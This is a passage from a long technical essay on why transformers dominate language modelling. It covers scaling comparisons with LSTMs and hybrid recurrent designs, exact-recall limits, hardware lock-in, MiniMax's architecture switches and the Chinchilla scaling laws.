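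The larger numbers from this work are extrapolations. Extending the fitted lines to the compute available in 2017 gives a 77-fold gap. At 2023 compute, the estimated gain from moving to "Kaplan-style" transformers is 352-fold. These models use the older components, and their developers split compute between model size and data using a 2020 rule that later research found inefficient.

These figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments. The paper's largest runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and all the final experiments together took three days on eight V100 processors. The paper's trend for leading models implies about 10²² FLOP for 2023, 100,000 times as much as the largest runs. Nobody has trained a plain LSTM at that scale to check whether the straight-line trend continues.

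Small errors in the exponents also change the estimate greatly over such a wide range of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, their estimate of the total gain from all innovations up to 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. Their central estimate was 3,360, but the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

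The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because its settings came mostly from a 2017 study of a model with 10 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs up. Switching off dropout alone, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They accept that a thorough search for better settings at every size might narrow the gap or even change the slope, and point out that researchers needed years to learn how to scale transformers well.

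A two-layer LSTM performed worse than the single-layer version at every size tested. This suggests that using one layer did not handicap the small LSTMs, but it leaves open whether depth would help an LSTM thousands of times larger. The LSTM's training signal ran back through only 32 tokens at a time, which probably made it harder to learn longer connections. The transformer was also at a disadvantage, because passages of 128 tokens gave it little chance to benefit from its direct access to distant words.

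### Earlier evidence on architecture and scaling

Before this work, most researchers thought architecture had little effect on scaling exponents. In 2017 Hestness and colleagues found no difference between LSTMs and recurrent highway networks in how loss fell as training data increased. In 2022 Bansal and colleagues found little difference among several transformer designs and transformer-LSTM hybrids.

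Neither result directly contradicts the newer one from Gundlach and colleagues. Hestness and colleagues compared two recurrent networks, so they couldn't have detected an advantage of transformers over recurrence. Bansal and colleagues studied only models with transformer parts. Both teams also measured exponents for data, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured them for compute. The closest earlier test supports the newer finding. In 2021, Droppo and Elibol found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs on speech.

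Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to 231 published evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months on average, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the total efficiency gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about 22,000-fold, though they observed no gain that large in their data.

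Their estimate for the transformer alone was 7.2 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. (The 60-fold estimate that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to them is probably a 61-fold figure they quote from Hernandez and Brown, who compared a transformer with a 2014 translation system.)

The figures of 7.2 and 352 measure different things. The formula behind the 7.2 gave every architecture the same exponents and let the transformer lower the loss only by a fixed percentage, so it could estimate an average advantage across the models in the dataset but not one that grew with compute. Ho and colleagues warned that the benefits of some innovations might depend on scale and that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers when models are small. They also tried formulas in which the exponents could change, and these fitted the data about equally well. Because the published results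 were too noisy to show which formula was right, the small controlled experiments are better evidence of how the advantage changes with compute.

Because transformers have a steeper scaling slope than LSTMs, their compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs keeps rising as developers spend more each year, even if the transformer design stays the same. The gain over an older transformer with the same exponent stays constant. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped large developers more than small ones, because only large developers could afford the scale at which the biggest gains appear.

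The growth in compute favoured transformers, which probably encouraged further spending on compute. Companies would have had less reason to pay for huge training runs if the available networks had made poor use of them. Ho and colleagues suggest their estimate may understate the transformer's importance if the architecture gave developers a productive way to use more compute.

### How newer recurrent designs scale

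The case against LSTMs is fairly strong, but it doesn't necessarily apply to later designs. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested a successor to the LSTM that trains in parallel and uses no attention in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a new state-space layer in *Mamba-3*. Merrill and colleagues tested their hybrid both in small controlled runs and at full size.

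| Study | Design | Baseline | Largest models compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | xLSTM, without attention | Transformer in the style of Llama 2 | 7 billion parameters | Lower loss for the same compute |
| Lahoti and colleagues | Mamba-3, without attention | Transformer with the same training | 1.5 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Average accuracy up to 2.2 points higher |
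| Merrill and colleagues | Hybrid with attention in a quarter of its layers | Olmo 3 | 7 billion parameters, about 6 trillion tokens | Same accuracy on a knowledge test with 49% fewer tokens |

The xLSTM study is the broadest, with 672 training runs that used between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer across this range. It also kept improving at a steady rate when the researchers trained small models on far more data than is optimal for training alone, which developers often do to make a model cheaper to run.

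Beck and colleagues attribute the advantage to model size. When they divided compute optimally between size and data, xLSTMs and transformers of the same size had similar losses. The xLSTM uses less compute to move information between tokens, so the same compute budget can train a larger model. The advantage therefore depends on the length of the text and on how much compute the baseline uses for attention. The main runs used sequences of 8,192 tokens, and every layer of the baseline had full attention. Many current transformers use less compute for attention because they have sliding windows or sparse attention, so the xLSTM might gain less against them. The team also includes the xLSTM's developers, who had more reason than most to tune it well.

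Mamba-3 comes from a team that includes the creators of the original Mamba. They trained it and a transformer at four sizes, from 180 million to 1.5 billion parameters. At the largest size, the transformer averaged 55.4% on a set of language tests, the basic Mamba-3 56.4%, and a variant that does more arithmetic with the same amount of state 57.6%. The models were trained on passages of about 2,000 tokens, so these results don't show how the designs compare on long documents.

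The Olmo comparison is the most useful for judging hybrids at a realistic size, because Merrill and colleagues kept most of the original training recipe. Their hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same loss on web text. After pre-training, the hybrid was ahead in mathematics and on multiple-choice questions but behind on code and general question answering. After a further stage of training, it led in every main category. That stage used a larger batch size and slightly different data than Olmo 3's did, so the architecture may not account for the whole difference.

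To measure scaling, researchers trained a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent network at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with the same data and settings. The fitted scaling exponents were statistically indistinguishable. When all three were given the same exponents, the coefficient on the part of the loss that depends on data was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. If the other terms in the formula are equal, the transformer needs about 1.8 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. The hybrid's advantage therefore looks like a constant factor, unlike the transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

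Even this advantage is uncertain at larger scales. At 10²² FLOP, the fitted curves predict a loss 0.042 lower for the hybrid than for the transformer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. The transformer's curve also missed the actual loss of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 by about 0.03, nearly as large as the predicted difference. The full-size training run is stronger evidence for the hybrid than the extrapolation is.

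*On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) also reports similar scaling trends for standard and linear attention in image models, based on three sizes of Vision Transformer. Lahoti and colleagues say only that Moonshot's Kimi Linear is one of a group of large hybrids that match pure transformers with much higher efficiency.

None of these comparisons shows that transformers gain more from added compute than the best linear-time designs do. If only average loss mattered, designs without attention should be serious competitors for the largest models. Models built on them have remained small, partly because of a weakness that barely affects average loss.

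### Why a fixed-size state limits exact recall

A model can predict most words in a text from grammar, general knowledge and the rough topic. Only a few words require it to find an exact detail from much earlier, such as a phone number or a variable name, so a model can be poor at recall and still have a low average loss.

A recurrent network's fixed-size state must eventually lose details as the text gets longer, as a counting argument shows. Suppose the state holds B bits, so it can take 2^B values, and the text lists the results of B + 1 coin tosses. There are twice as many possible texts as states, so at least two texts must leave the network in the same state. These texts differ in at least one toss. If someone asks about that toss, the network must give the same answer for both texts, so it will be wrong for one of them.

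If the question came first, the recurrent network could store only the toss it needed and ignore the others. When the question comes last, the network has to select what to keep before receiving it. A transformer avoids this problem because it can search its key-value cache after receiving the question.

Lookups in linear-time layers usually become less accurate well before the layers use every bit of their state. In Olmo Hybrid, each key in a Gated DeltaNet head is a vector of 96 numbers, so at most 96 keys can be perpendicular to one another. A lookup returns a stored value cleanly only if its key doesn't overlap with the others. With more than 96 keys, some must overlap, so some lookups return a mixture of stored values. Later layers may be able to correct a slight mixture, but this gets harder as more facts accumulate.

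In return, each of these layers stores only about 1 MiB of state. Merrill and colleagues calculate that a grouped-query attention layer in a model of this shape would store 128 MiB for a context of about 32,000 tokens.

Tests of small models show the weakness in recall. Merrill and colleagues trained networks to read a list of ones and zeros and then report the entry at a given position. With 128 entries, the purely recurrent network was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The transformer was nearly perfect, and the hybrid made no errors.

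Mamba-3 had the same difficulty with real documents, even though it beat the transformer on average accuracy. In this table, the hybrid has one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers, and all the models have 1.5 billion parameters.

| Test | Transformer | Mamba-3, basic version | Mamba-3 hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts from web pages | 48.9 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| Extracting facts from regulatory documents | 58.4 | 23.4 | 65.9 |
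| Answering trivia questions | 67.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| Finding a planted item in 4,096 tokens | 0.0 | 88.2 | 36.2 |

A few attention layers were enough for the hybrid to outscore the transformer on the extraction tests. The trivia scores hardly differ, so the weakness is specific to certain kinds of recall.

In the last row, the transformer found the planted item every time at 2,048 tokens, its training length, but never at twice that length. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that its method of encoding position caused the failure. An extra normalisation step raised the hybrid's score on this test from 36.2 to 100, but lowered its score on regulatory documents from 65.9 to 52.4. They describe hybrids as complex and often unintuitive, but they expect developers to use linear layers mainly in hybrids, because attention makes up for the linear layers' weak retrieval.

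### What recurrence adds to attention

Attention repairs a defect in recurrent layers, but recurrent layers can follow a long series of changes, which is difficult with attention. Even a developer with enough memory to use attention everywhere may therefore have reason to keep some recurrent layers.

A person can follow a ball hidden under one of several cups by updating its position each time someone swaps two cups. A recurrent layer can do the same, updating once per token. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so unless it writes out intermediate results, it has the same number of consecutive steps however many swaps there are. Merrill and colleagues tested whether models could give the final value of a variable after many updates. The transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of updates grew, while a recurrent network and a hybrid model stayed nearly perfect.

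This ability depends on a small detail of the update rule. An ordinary delta rule can shrink or erase what the state holds for a key. Olmo Hybrid doubles the strength of the erasing step, which also lets the layer reverse the sign of the stored content. Without this option, the recurrent network's accuracy on the same task dropped to about 22% after 128 updates.

The next test combined the two skills by requiring the network to follow changes to a set of pointers and use the result to look up an entry in a list. The transformer and the recurrent network both got worse as the task became harder, while the hybrid remained essentially perfect. Without sign reversal, the hybrid fell to 57% on the hardest version.

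Merrill and colleagues also argue mathematically that a hybrid can solve this kind of problem when neither of its components can alone, though part of their proof relies on an unproven conjecture from complexity theory. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) reaches a similar kind of result without such a conjecture. Its hybrid again uses attention for retrieval and recurrent layers for tracking changes.

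It is less clear how much this helps with ordinary language modelling. Merrill and colleagues suggest that a model that can represent more kinds of task can learn more from the same text. This would explain why the hybrid needs less data, but they leave the hypothesis for others to test. Kimi Linear and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 are also hybrids, but their linear layers lack the sign reversal that was so important in the experiments. Their developers evidently had other reasons to mix the two kinds of layer, and saving memory is an obvious candidate.

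Exact recall is thus a good technical reason to keep some attention, but not to use it in every layer. The results for hybrids suggest that attention in a quarter of the layers, or even a sixth, can be enough for models of up to 7 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is far larger, and no published experiment compares a hybrid and a transformer of its size under matched conditions. Merrill and colleagues write that researchers still disagree about whether the benefits justify the risk and effort of scaling up a different architecture.

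## How hardware, software and habit keep the transformer in place

The hybrid that Merrill and colleagues trained needed much less text than a comparable transformer to reach the same loss, yet most language models published in 2026 still have attention in every block. Developers may doubt that the advantage holds at larger scales. So much code, hardware and experience has also built up around the transformer that even a better design might not justify the effort of switching. Economists have debated such cases since the 1980s.

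### Path dependence and lock-in

An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on earlier events, including accidents, and not only on the options' current merits. The economic historian Paul David made the idea famous in 1985 with an article on the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David argued that this loop preserved QWERTY even though the Dvorak layout of the 1930s was faster. He thought such loops arise when the parts of a system have to match, when each new user lowers costs for the others, and when people can't easily recover investments such as training.

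In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled how this can leave users with the design that is worse in the long run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that design A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while design B starts at 5 but gains 0.3. The first user picks A, and so does everyone after, because B stays at 5 without adopters. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20 to the next user, but B would have been worth 35 with as many adopters. In Arthur's fuller model, users have different tastes and arrive in random order, so a chance run of early adopters can decide which design takes over.

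The 101st user in this example faces lock-in, a state in which a better option exists or could be developed but users stay with the present one because switching would leave them worse off. This user would get 5 instead of 20 by switching alone, although everyone would gain by switching together. If A had been worth more than B at every level of adoption, A would dominate on merit and there would be no lock-in, even if its early history had been accidental.

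Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that economists had hardly ever shown a case of lock-in to an inferior technology. In 1990 they re-examined the keyboard evidence and found that the tests favouring Dvorak were poorly controlled, while a later government test found no advantage in retraining typists. They also argued that it is not a failure to make a choice that looks wrong only in hindsight, or to keep an inferior product when replacing it would cost more than the improvement is worth. By this standard, proving that lock-in to the transformer is harmful would require showing that a better design exists and that switching to it would be worth the cost. This is hard to show for a technology that improves with use, because nobody knows how good an undeveloped rival could become.

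### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) applied a similar argument to computing research. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her earliest case is Charles Babbage, who designed a general-purpose programmable machine in 1837 but never built it, partly because he couldn't get parts that were precise enough. Engineers rediscovered ideas such as conditional branching about a century later, when electronics made them practical.

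Neural networks are a closer parallel. By 1989 researchers had combined convolutional networks with backpropagation, the method for calculating how each weight affects the loss, but by Hooker's count wide acceptance took roughly another three decades. Ordinary processors worked through instructions one after another and fetched data through a narrow channel, which made them slow at multiplying matrices. Specialised machines such as the Connection Machine of 1985 favoured logic programming, as did LISP and Prolog, the languages that AI students had to learn. Neural networks spread only after researchers adopted graphics processors (GPUs), which were made for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

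Capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, because their unusual operations didn't reduce neatly to matrix multiplication.

Neural networks were held back for a long time, until suitable hardware existed. Hardware clearly put capsule networks at a disadvantage too, but nobody knows whether they would otherwise have beaten their rivals. Hooker accepts that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. She expected specialisation to increase the disadvantage for new ideas, since a new chip took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop and recovered its cost only if it stayed in use for more than three years. This gave chip designers good reason to build for existing models.

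*Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the argument to the transformer. A graph neural network passes information only along chosen links, such as the bonds in a molecule, while a transformer links every token to every other. Following only the useful links takes less arithmetic, but the irregular pattern makes graph networks orders of magnitude slower to train on current hardware. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, goes further, claiming that GPU economics made the transformer the easiest choice rather than a principled one. His main evidence is that different regions of the brain have different structures, which doesn't show that an AI model built that way would perform better.

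The word "lottery" also overstates the role of luck. Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer to suit the hardware, removing recurrence largely so that training could use parallel processors. The transformer's parallelism may also remain an advantage, because chipmakers now make chips faster mainly by having them do more operations at once.

### Why matrix multiplication suits graphics processors

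Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ FLOP. A processor can compute all n² entries of the result in parallel because none depends on another. It uses each input number n times, so it can fetch the number from memory once and reuse it. At two bytes per number, reading both matrices and writing the result moves at least 6n² bytes, which gives up to n/3 FLOP per byte moved.

That ratio matters because GPUs calculate much faster than they can read from memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists Nvidia's H100 at about 990 trillion FLOP per second, with a memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second. To run at full speed, the chip must therefore do almost 300 FLOP for each byte it reads, a ratio it reaches when multiplying two matrices with about 890 rows and columns each. When it multiplies a matrix by a single vector, it uses each weight only once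 and reaches about 0.3% of its peak speed.

During training, a transformer processes thousands of tokens together, so it easily forms large matrices. LSTMs also consist mostly of matrix multiplications, but at each step they can process only one token from each text in the batch. With 64 texts, an LSTM does about 64 FLOP per byte of weights read from memory, which limits an H100 to roughly 22% of its peak speed unless the weights fit into the small, fast memory on the chip.

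*The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* (Anthony, Hatef and colleagues, 2024) found that matrix multiplication takes up 68.3% of the running time of medium-sized transformers and 94.9% for large ones. A rival architecture that spends much of its time on other operations therefore makes less use of the chip's main strength, matrix multiplication, and the penalty grows with model size.

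They also found a small, clear case of habit. GPUs divide a matrix multiplication into tiles, and Nvidia's A100 can work on 108 tiles at once. A job with 109 tiles takes almost twice as long because the last tile needs a second round. The chip also works best when certain dimensions are multiples of 64. GPT-3's 2.7-billion-parameter version split 2,560 numbers among 32 attention heads, which gave each head 80. Using 40 heads would have given each head 64.

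At least five later projects copied GPT-3's shape, although Anthony and colleagues found that small changes could make a model of this size train almost 20% faster. Researchers often copied it to make comparisons cleaner, so the inefficient shape became "locked in as the standard". Unlike the keyboard, this case comes close to meeting Liebowitz and Margolis's test, because changing the shape before training costs almost nothing.

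### Advantages that grow with use

Each new transformer makes the next one a little cheaper or better, which economists call increasing returns. Attention code is an example. A simple program writes the whole table of attention scores to the GPU's main memory and then reads it back. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues released in 2022, avoids this by processing the table in small tiles on the chip and keeping running totals for the softmax. Every model with softmax attention can use it, but linear attention needs its own code.

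Haohai Sun, who led pre-training for MiniMax's M2 model, wrote in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (2025) that many linear attention designs are limited by memory speed even during training, which leaves much of the GPU's computing power unused. In theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention once the input reaches a few thousand tokens, but Sun named several problems that developers had to solve before they would see that saving in practice.

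Prefix caching saves work when many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, by storing the result of processing that text. With a transformer, the server can cut the key-value cache at any token and reuse the part that two requests share. A linear-time layer merges everything into one state, so the server needs a copy saved at exactly the right point. In speculative decoding, a quick method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. If the model rejects part of the draft, a transformer's server just deletes a few cache entries, but with a linear-time layer the server has to restore an earlier state. Linear attention is also more sensitive to rounding, probably because it updates the same state thousands of times.

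Training experience is harder to copy than code. Developers know which settings work for transformers of many sizes, but Sun warned that other designs can react differently to the same data and optimiser. Specialist staff are also scarce, and MiniMax estimates that an experienced team needs one to two weeks to write one fast matrix-multiplication routine for one generation of Nvidia chips.

Hardware makers have followed the demand for transformers. Nvidia put a "Transformer Engine" into the H100 in 2022. Despite the name, it mainly speeds up low-precision matrix multiplication, so other designs can benefit too. In 2024, the American start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers. A buyer of such chips would have a strong reason to avoid recurrent layers.

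How much of this a developer loses depends on how far the new design departs from the old one:

| Existing asset | Sparse attention | Hybrid | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs and matrix-multiplication code | Reusable | Reusable | Reusable |
| Fast softmax attention code | Reusable after changes | Reusable in the attention layers | Not needed |
| Software for the key-value cache | Reusable after changes | Needs additions for the fixed-size states | Needs a replacement |
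| Knowledge of good settings | Mostly applies | Partly applies | Applies least |

This may be one reason developers have changed the transformer by replacing individual parts. A developer that adopts sparse attention can keep most of its tools, while one that drops attention altogether has to rebuild many of them.

### When switching pays

Poor software can cancel out a real improvement. Suppose a new design needs only two thirds of the transformer's FLOP for the same result, so it is 1.5 times as efficient in theory. Its first version runs at half the transformer's hardware utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that a program achieves. After a year of engineering, it reaches 90% of the transformer's utilisation. The transformer and both versions of the new design each run on 10,000 H100s.

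| | Transformer | New design, first version | New design, improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP needed | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Hardware utilisation | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Training time | 8.8 days | 11.7 days | 6.5 days |
| Relative cost | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.74 |

The first version of the design costs a third more than the transformer, even though it does a third less arithmetic. It would break even at a utilisation of about 27%. Someone who judged the design by its first running times would reject it, even though the improved version costs 26% less than the transformer.

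Suppose the improvement takes 40 engineers a year at $500,000 each, or $20 million in total. If it cuts costs by 26%, the developer recovers the $20 million once the improvement has replaced about $77 million of spending on training and using transformers. A company that spends $1 billion a year on them would reach that point in about four weeks. If only one such project in four succeeds, the successful one has to replace about $310 million of spending to cover the cost of all four. This estimate leaves out delays and the risk of ending up with a worse model.

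Smaller developers have much less to gain. MiniMax spent $534,700 renting hardware for the reinforcement-learning stage of its M1 model, in which the model practised on problems and received rewards for good answers. A 26% saving on that run would be about $139,000, well below the yearly cost of one engineer in this example. A small company may therefore do best to wait until a larger one publishes a design and its code. The transformer would then keep its lead for a while even if everyone understood the alternatives and acted sensibly.

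Low utilisation matters less when the theoretical gain is large. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) cut the arithmetic of attention by a factor of 28.4 for texts of a million tokens. The measured speed-up was smaller, because selecting tokens takes time and makes memory access less regular, but their method still read the prompt 14.2 times faster than full attention and generated text 7.6 times faster.

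### MiniMax's changes of design

MiniMax switched designs twice in about a year and published its reasons, which makes it a useful test of how strong the lock-in is.

| Model | Released | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | June 2025 | One full-attention layer after every seven linear layers |
| M2 | October 2025 | Full attention in all 62 layers |
| M3 | Mid-2026 | Sparse attention |

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) presents M1 as a way to produce long chains of reasoning with less computation. In theory, M1 needs about a quarter of the FLOP that DeepSeek's R1 needs to generate 100,000 tokens. But its linear-attention layers caused problems that other developers' work on transformers had not prepared MiniMax for. Training sometimes became unstable when MiniMax lengthened the training texts too quickly. During reinforcement learning, the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them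 calculated with different precision, which stopped the model's rewards from rising until the team found a fix.

MiniMax returned to full attention with M2, and Sun put quality first among the reasons. The company's earlier hybrids had matched full attention on standard tests, but at a larger scale they were clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The team created new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but still couldn't be sure that the tests would predict performance in an even larger model or that no other weaknesses remained. Checking properly would have taken a great deal of compute, which efficient attention was meant to save.

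Immature software was another reason, but Sun expected engineers to solve those problems. MiniMax's account therefore supports merit more than lock-in as the explanation. But a developer has to prove that a new design has no hidden weaknesses, while nobody asks for the same proof before using full attention. This makes switching harder even if the new design turns out to be just as good.

MiniMax's published scores for M2 compare full attention with a mixture of full attention and sliding windows, not with linear attention. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the two versions scored 85.5 and 85.6 on a general knowledge test, but on a test of finding common words in 128,000 tokens, the score fell from 90 to 72 with sliding windows. After further training, results were mixed for shorter texts, but the version with sliding windows did clearly worse on tasks longer than 32,000 tokens.

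This comparison may have been unfair to sliding windows. MiniMax converted models that had been trained with full attention, and Sun suspected that the heads responsible for looking things up had formed early and could hardly adapt later. Some of the difficulty of switching would then lie in the trained weights. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says that a mixture of windowed and full attention matched or even beat full attention once each head could learn to ignore the available tokens. Sun had ruled out the lack of this ability as the reason for MiniMax's failure, so the two companies' findings remain hard to reconcile.

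Many readers took MiniMax's M2 as proof that efficient attention had failed. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, Scholak (2025), whose own team was building hybrids, objected that MiniMax had not said this. M3 supported his objection, but not the case for linear attention. Lai and colleagues kept the softmax to "maximally reuse existing software and hardware infrastructure", so switching costs influenced the new design.

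M3's method resembles DeepSeek's sparse attention, but its indexer selects blocks of 128 tokens rather than single tokens. For each query, it picks 16 blocks per group of heads, again 2,048 tokens in total, and always includes the most recent block. The indexer still scores every earlier token, so the total work remains quadratic. At a million tokens, the paper's formula implies that the indexer does about nine tenths of the remaining attention arithmetic.

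The researchers tested this method on models with 109 billion parameters. One used sparse attention almost from the start, while the other trained on 2.6 trillion tokens with full attention, then on 400 billion more after switching to sparse attention. Both scored close to a full-attention model on most tests, so a developer could convert a finished transformer and keep most of its training. Unlike sliding windows, the indexer can select a relevant passage from anywhere in the text, which may be why this conversion worked better.

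### Signs that the lock-in is loose

The spread of hybrids is the best evidence that developers can leave the standard design. In late 2025, Raschka wrote in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that he had never seen the older kinds of linear attention in a leading open-weight model, because they reduced accuracy. By then Alibaba and Moonshot had released hybrids with newer linear layers. Moonshot's Kimi Linear had 48 billion parameters, and Raschka wondered whether the company would use the same approach in K3. Within a year Moonshot had done so, and K3 was about 58 times as large as Kimi Linear.

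Software can also adapt quickly when a developer wants it to. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, supported M3 on the day of its release, including prefix caching, speculative decoding and the new attention method. An unknown team with an unusual design would probably wait longer for such support, because fewer people would want to run its models.

Investors are also funding bigger departures from current methods. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reported in January 2026 that Flapping Airplanes had raised $180 million to build models that learn from much less data, possibly without the usual method of adjusting weights. Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, was seeking $500 million to $1 billion for models that need a hundredth of the data and keep learning from experience. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI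 scientist, started AMI Labs to build models that learn how the world works without predicting every detail. Pathway published a brain-inspired language model called Dragon Hatchling in 2025. Much of this money backs new training methods as well as new architectures, and it shows only that investors think a better approach is possible.

Tworek told an interviewer that he left OpenAI because such basic research was no longer a priority there. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, criticized the industry's focus on scaling in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. CTech quotes him as saying that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" and that everyone began doing the same thing. He said companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, and that he now saw ideas as a bigger bottleneck than compute. His criticism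 covers the whole practice of pre-training ever larger models, and the transformer is only one part of that. He also has a stake in the argument, since his company depends on the value of new ideas.

### How to tell merit from lottery

The most informative experiment would be to train a transformer and a rival architecture at frontier scale, tune both with equal effort, and compare them on the tasks people need done, including exact recall. The comparison would have to include both the FLOP each one used and the money it cost.

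| Result | Likely explanation for the transformer's dominance |
|---|---|
| The transformer performs better for the same FLOP | Merit |
| The rival performs better for the same FLOP but costs more on every available chip | Hardware lottery |
| The rival could be cheaper, but only after engineering that no single developer can recoup | Lock-in |
| The rival is already better and cheaper, but few developers use it | Habit or lack of information |

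In small experiments, the plain LSTM falls in the first row. Beck and colleagues' xLSTM achieved lower average loss than a transformer for the same number of FLOPs, but average loss is a poor measure of recall. No frontier-scale comparison exists for designs without attention.

AI models that write fast code could help show whether the transformer persists because hardware and software favour it or because attention works better. MiniMax reports that its M3 model spent about 24 hours improving a matrix-multiplication routine without help and raised the routine's hardware utilisation from 7.6% to 71.3%. This is the company's own demonstration, on one of the best-documented problems in GPU programming, so an unfamiliar recurrent layer might be much harder. But if AI models can write fast code for any design, one of the transformer's main advantages will shrink. If that advantage was the main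 reason for the transformer's dominance, many competitive models without attention should then appear. If developers still kept attention in a sixth or a quarter of their layers, its ability to look up exact details would be the better explanation.

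## How scaling laws raise the cost of a frontier model

A developer can improve its models without replacing the transformer by making them larger and training them on more text. The gains are regular enough that researchers forecast them from small experiments, using fitted formulas called scaling laws. In these formulas, each further improvement of the same size multiplies the compute needed, so the cost of building a frontier model can rise even as chips get cheaper.

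### The loss formula and the best use of compute

The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, L is the loss after pre-training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite training data. Together, these two terms make up the reducible loss. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by training many models and fitting the curve to the results.

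Training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to change the weights takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP. The estimate leaves out the computation for scoring token pairs in attention, which is small for short texts. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count towards C.

With a fixed budget, a model twice as large can train on only half as much text. To find the best split, replace D with C/(6N) in the loss formula and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives

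αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more text. Solving for N and D gives

N = G(C/6)^a and D = (1/G)(C/6)^b

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)). If α and β are about equal, a and b are both about one half, so model and text should grow together. Putting these values back into the formula makes both reducible terms proportional to C^−γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β). This γ is the scaling exponent for compute, the same quantity that was larger for transformers than for LSTMs.

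### How researchers corrected the split

The first widely used rule for dividing compute between model size and training data favored model size. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss fell smoothly as models, data and compute grew, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. They concluded that the number of parameters (N) should grow with compute (C) as C^0.73, and the number of training tokens (D) only as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute would then make its model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

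Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used about as much compute as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher.

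Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced most of the disagreement to details of the earlier experiments. They first reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for model size, which was 0.88 before an adjustment for batch size. Counting the computation in the model's last layer lowered it to 0.70. Shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which training gradually speeds up, lowered it further to 0.60. The old warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens regardless of the length of the run, which was too long for small models. Better training settings for each model size closed most of the remaining gap.

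The Chinchilla work had an error of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by the research institute Epoch AI, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The original formula fitted them badly and implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although two other methods in the same paper supported 20. Hoffmann's team confirmed the cause: their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula is

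L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

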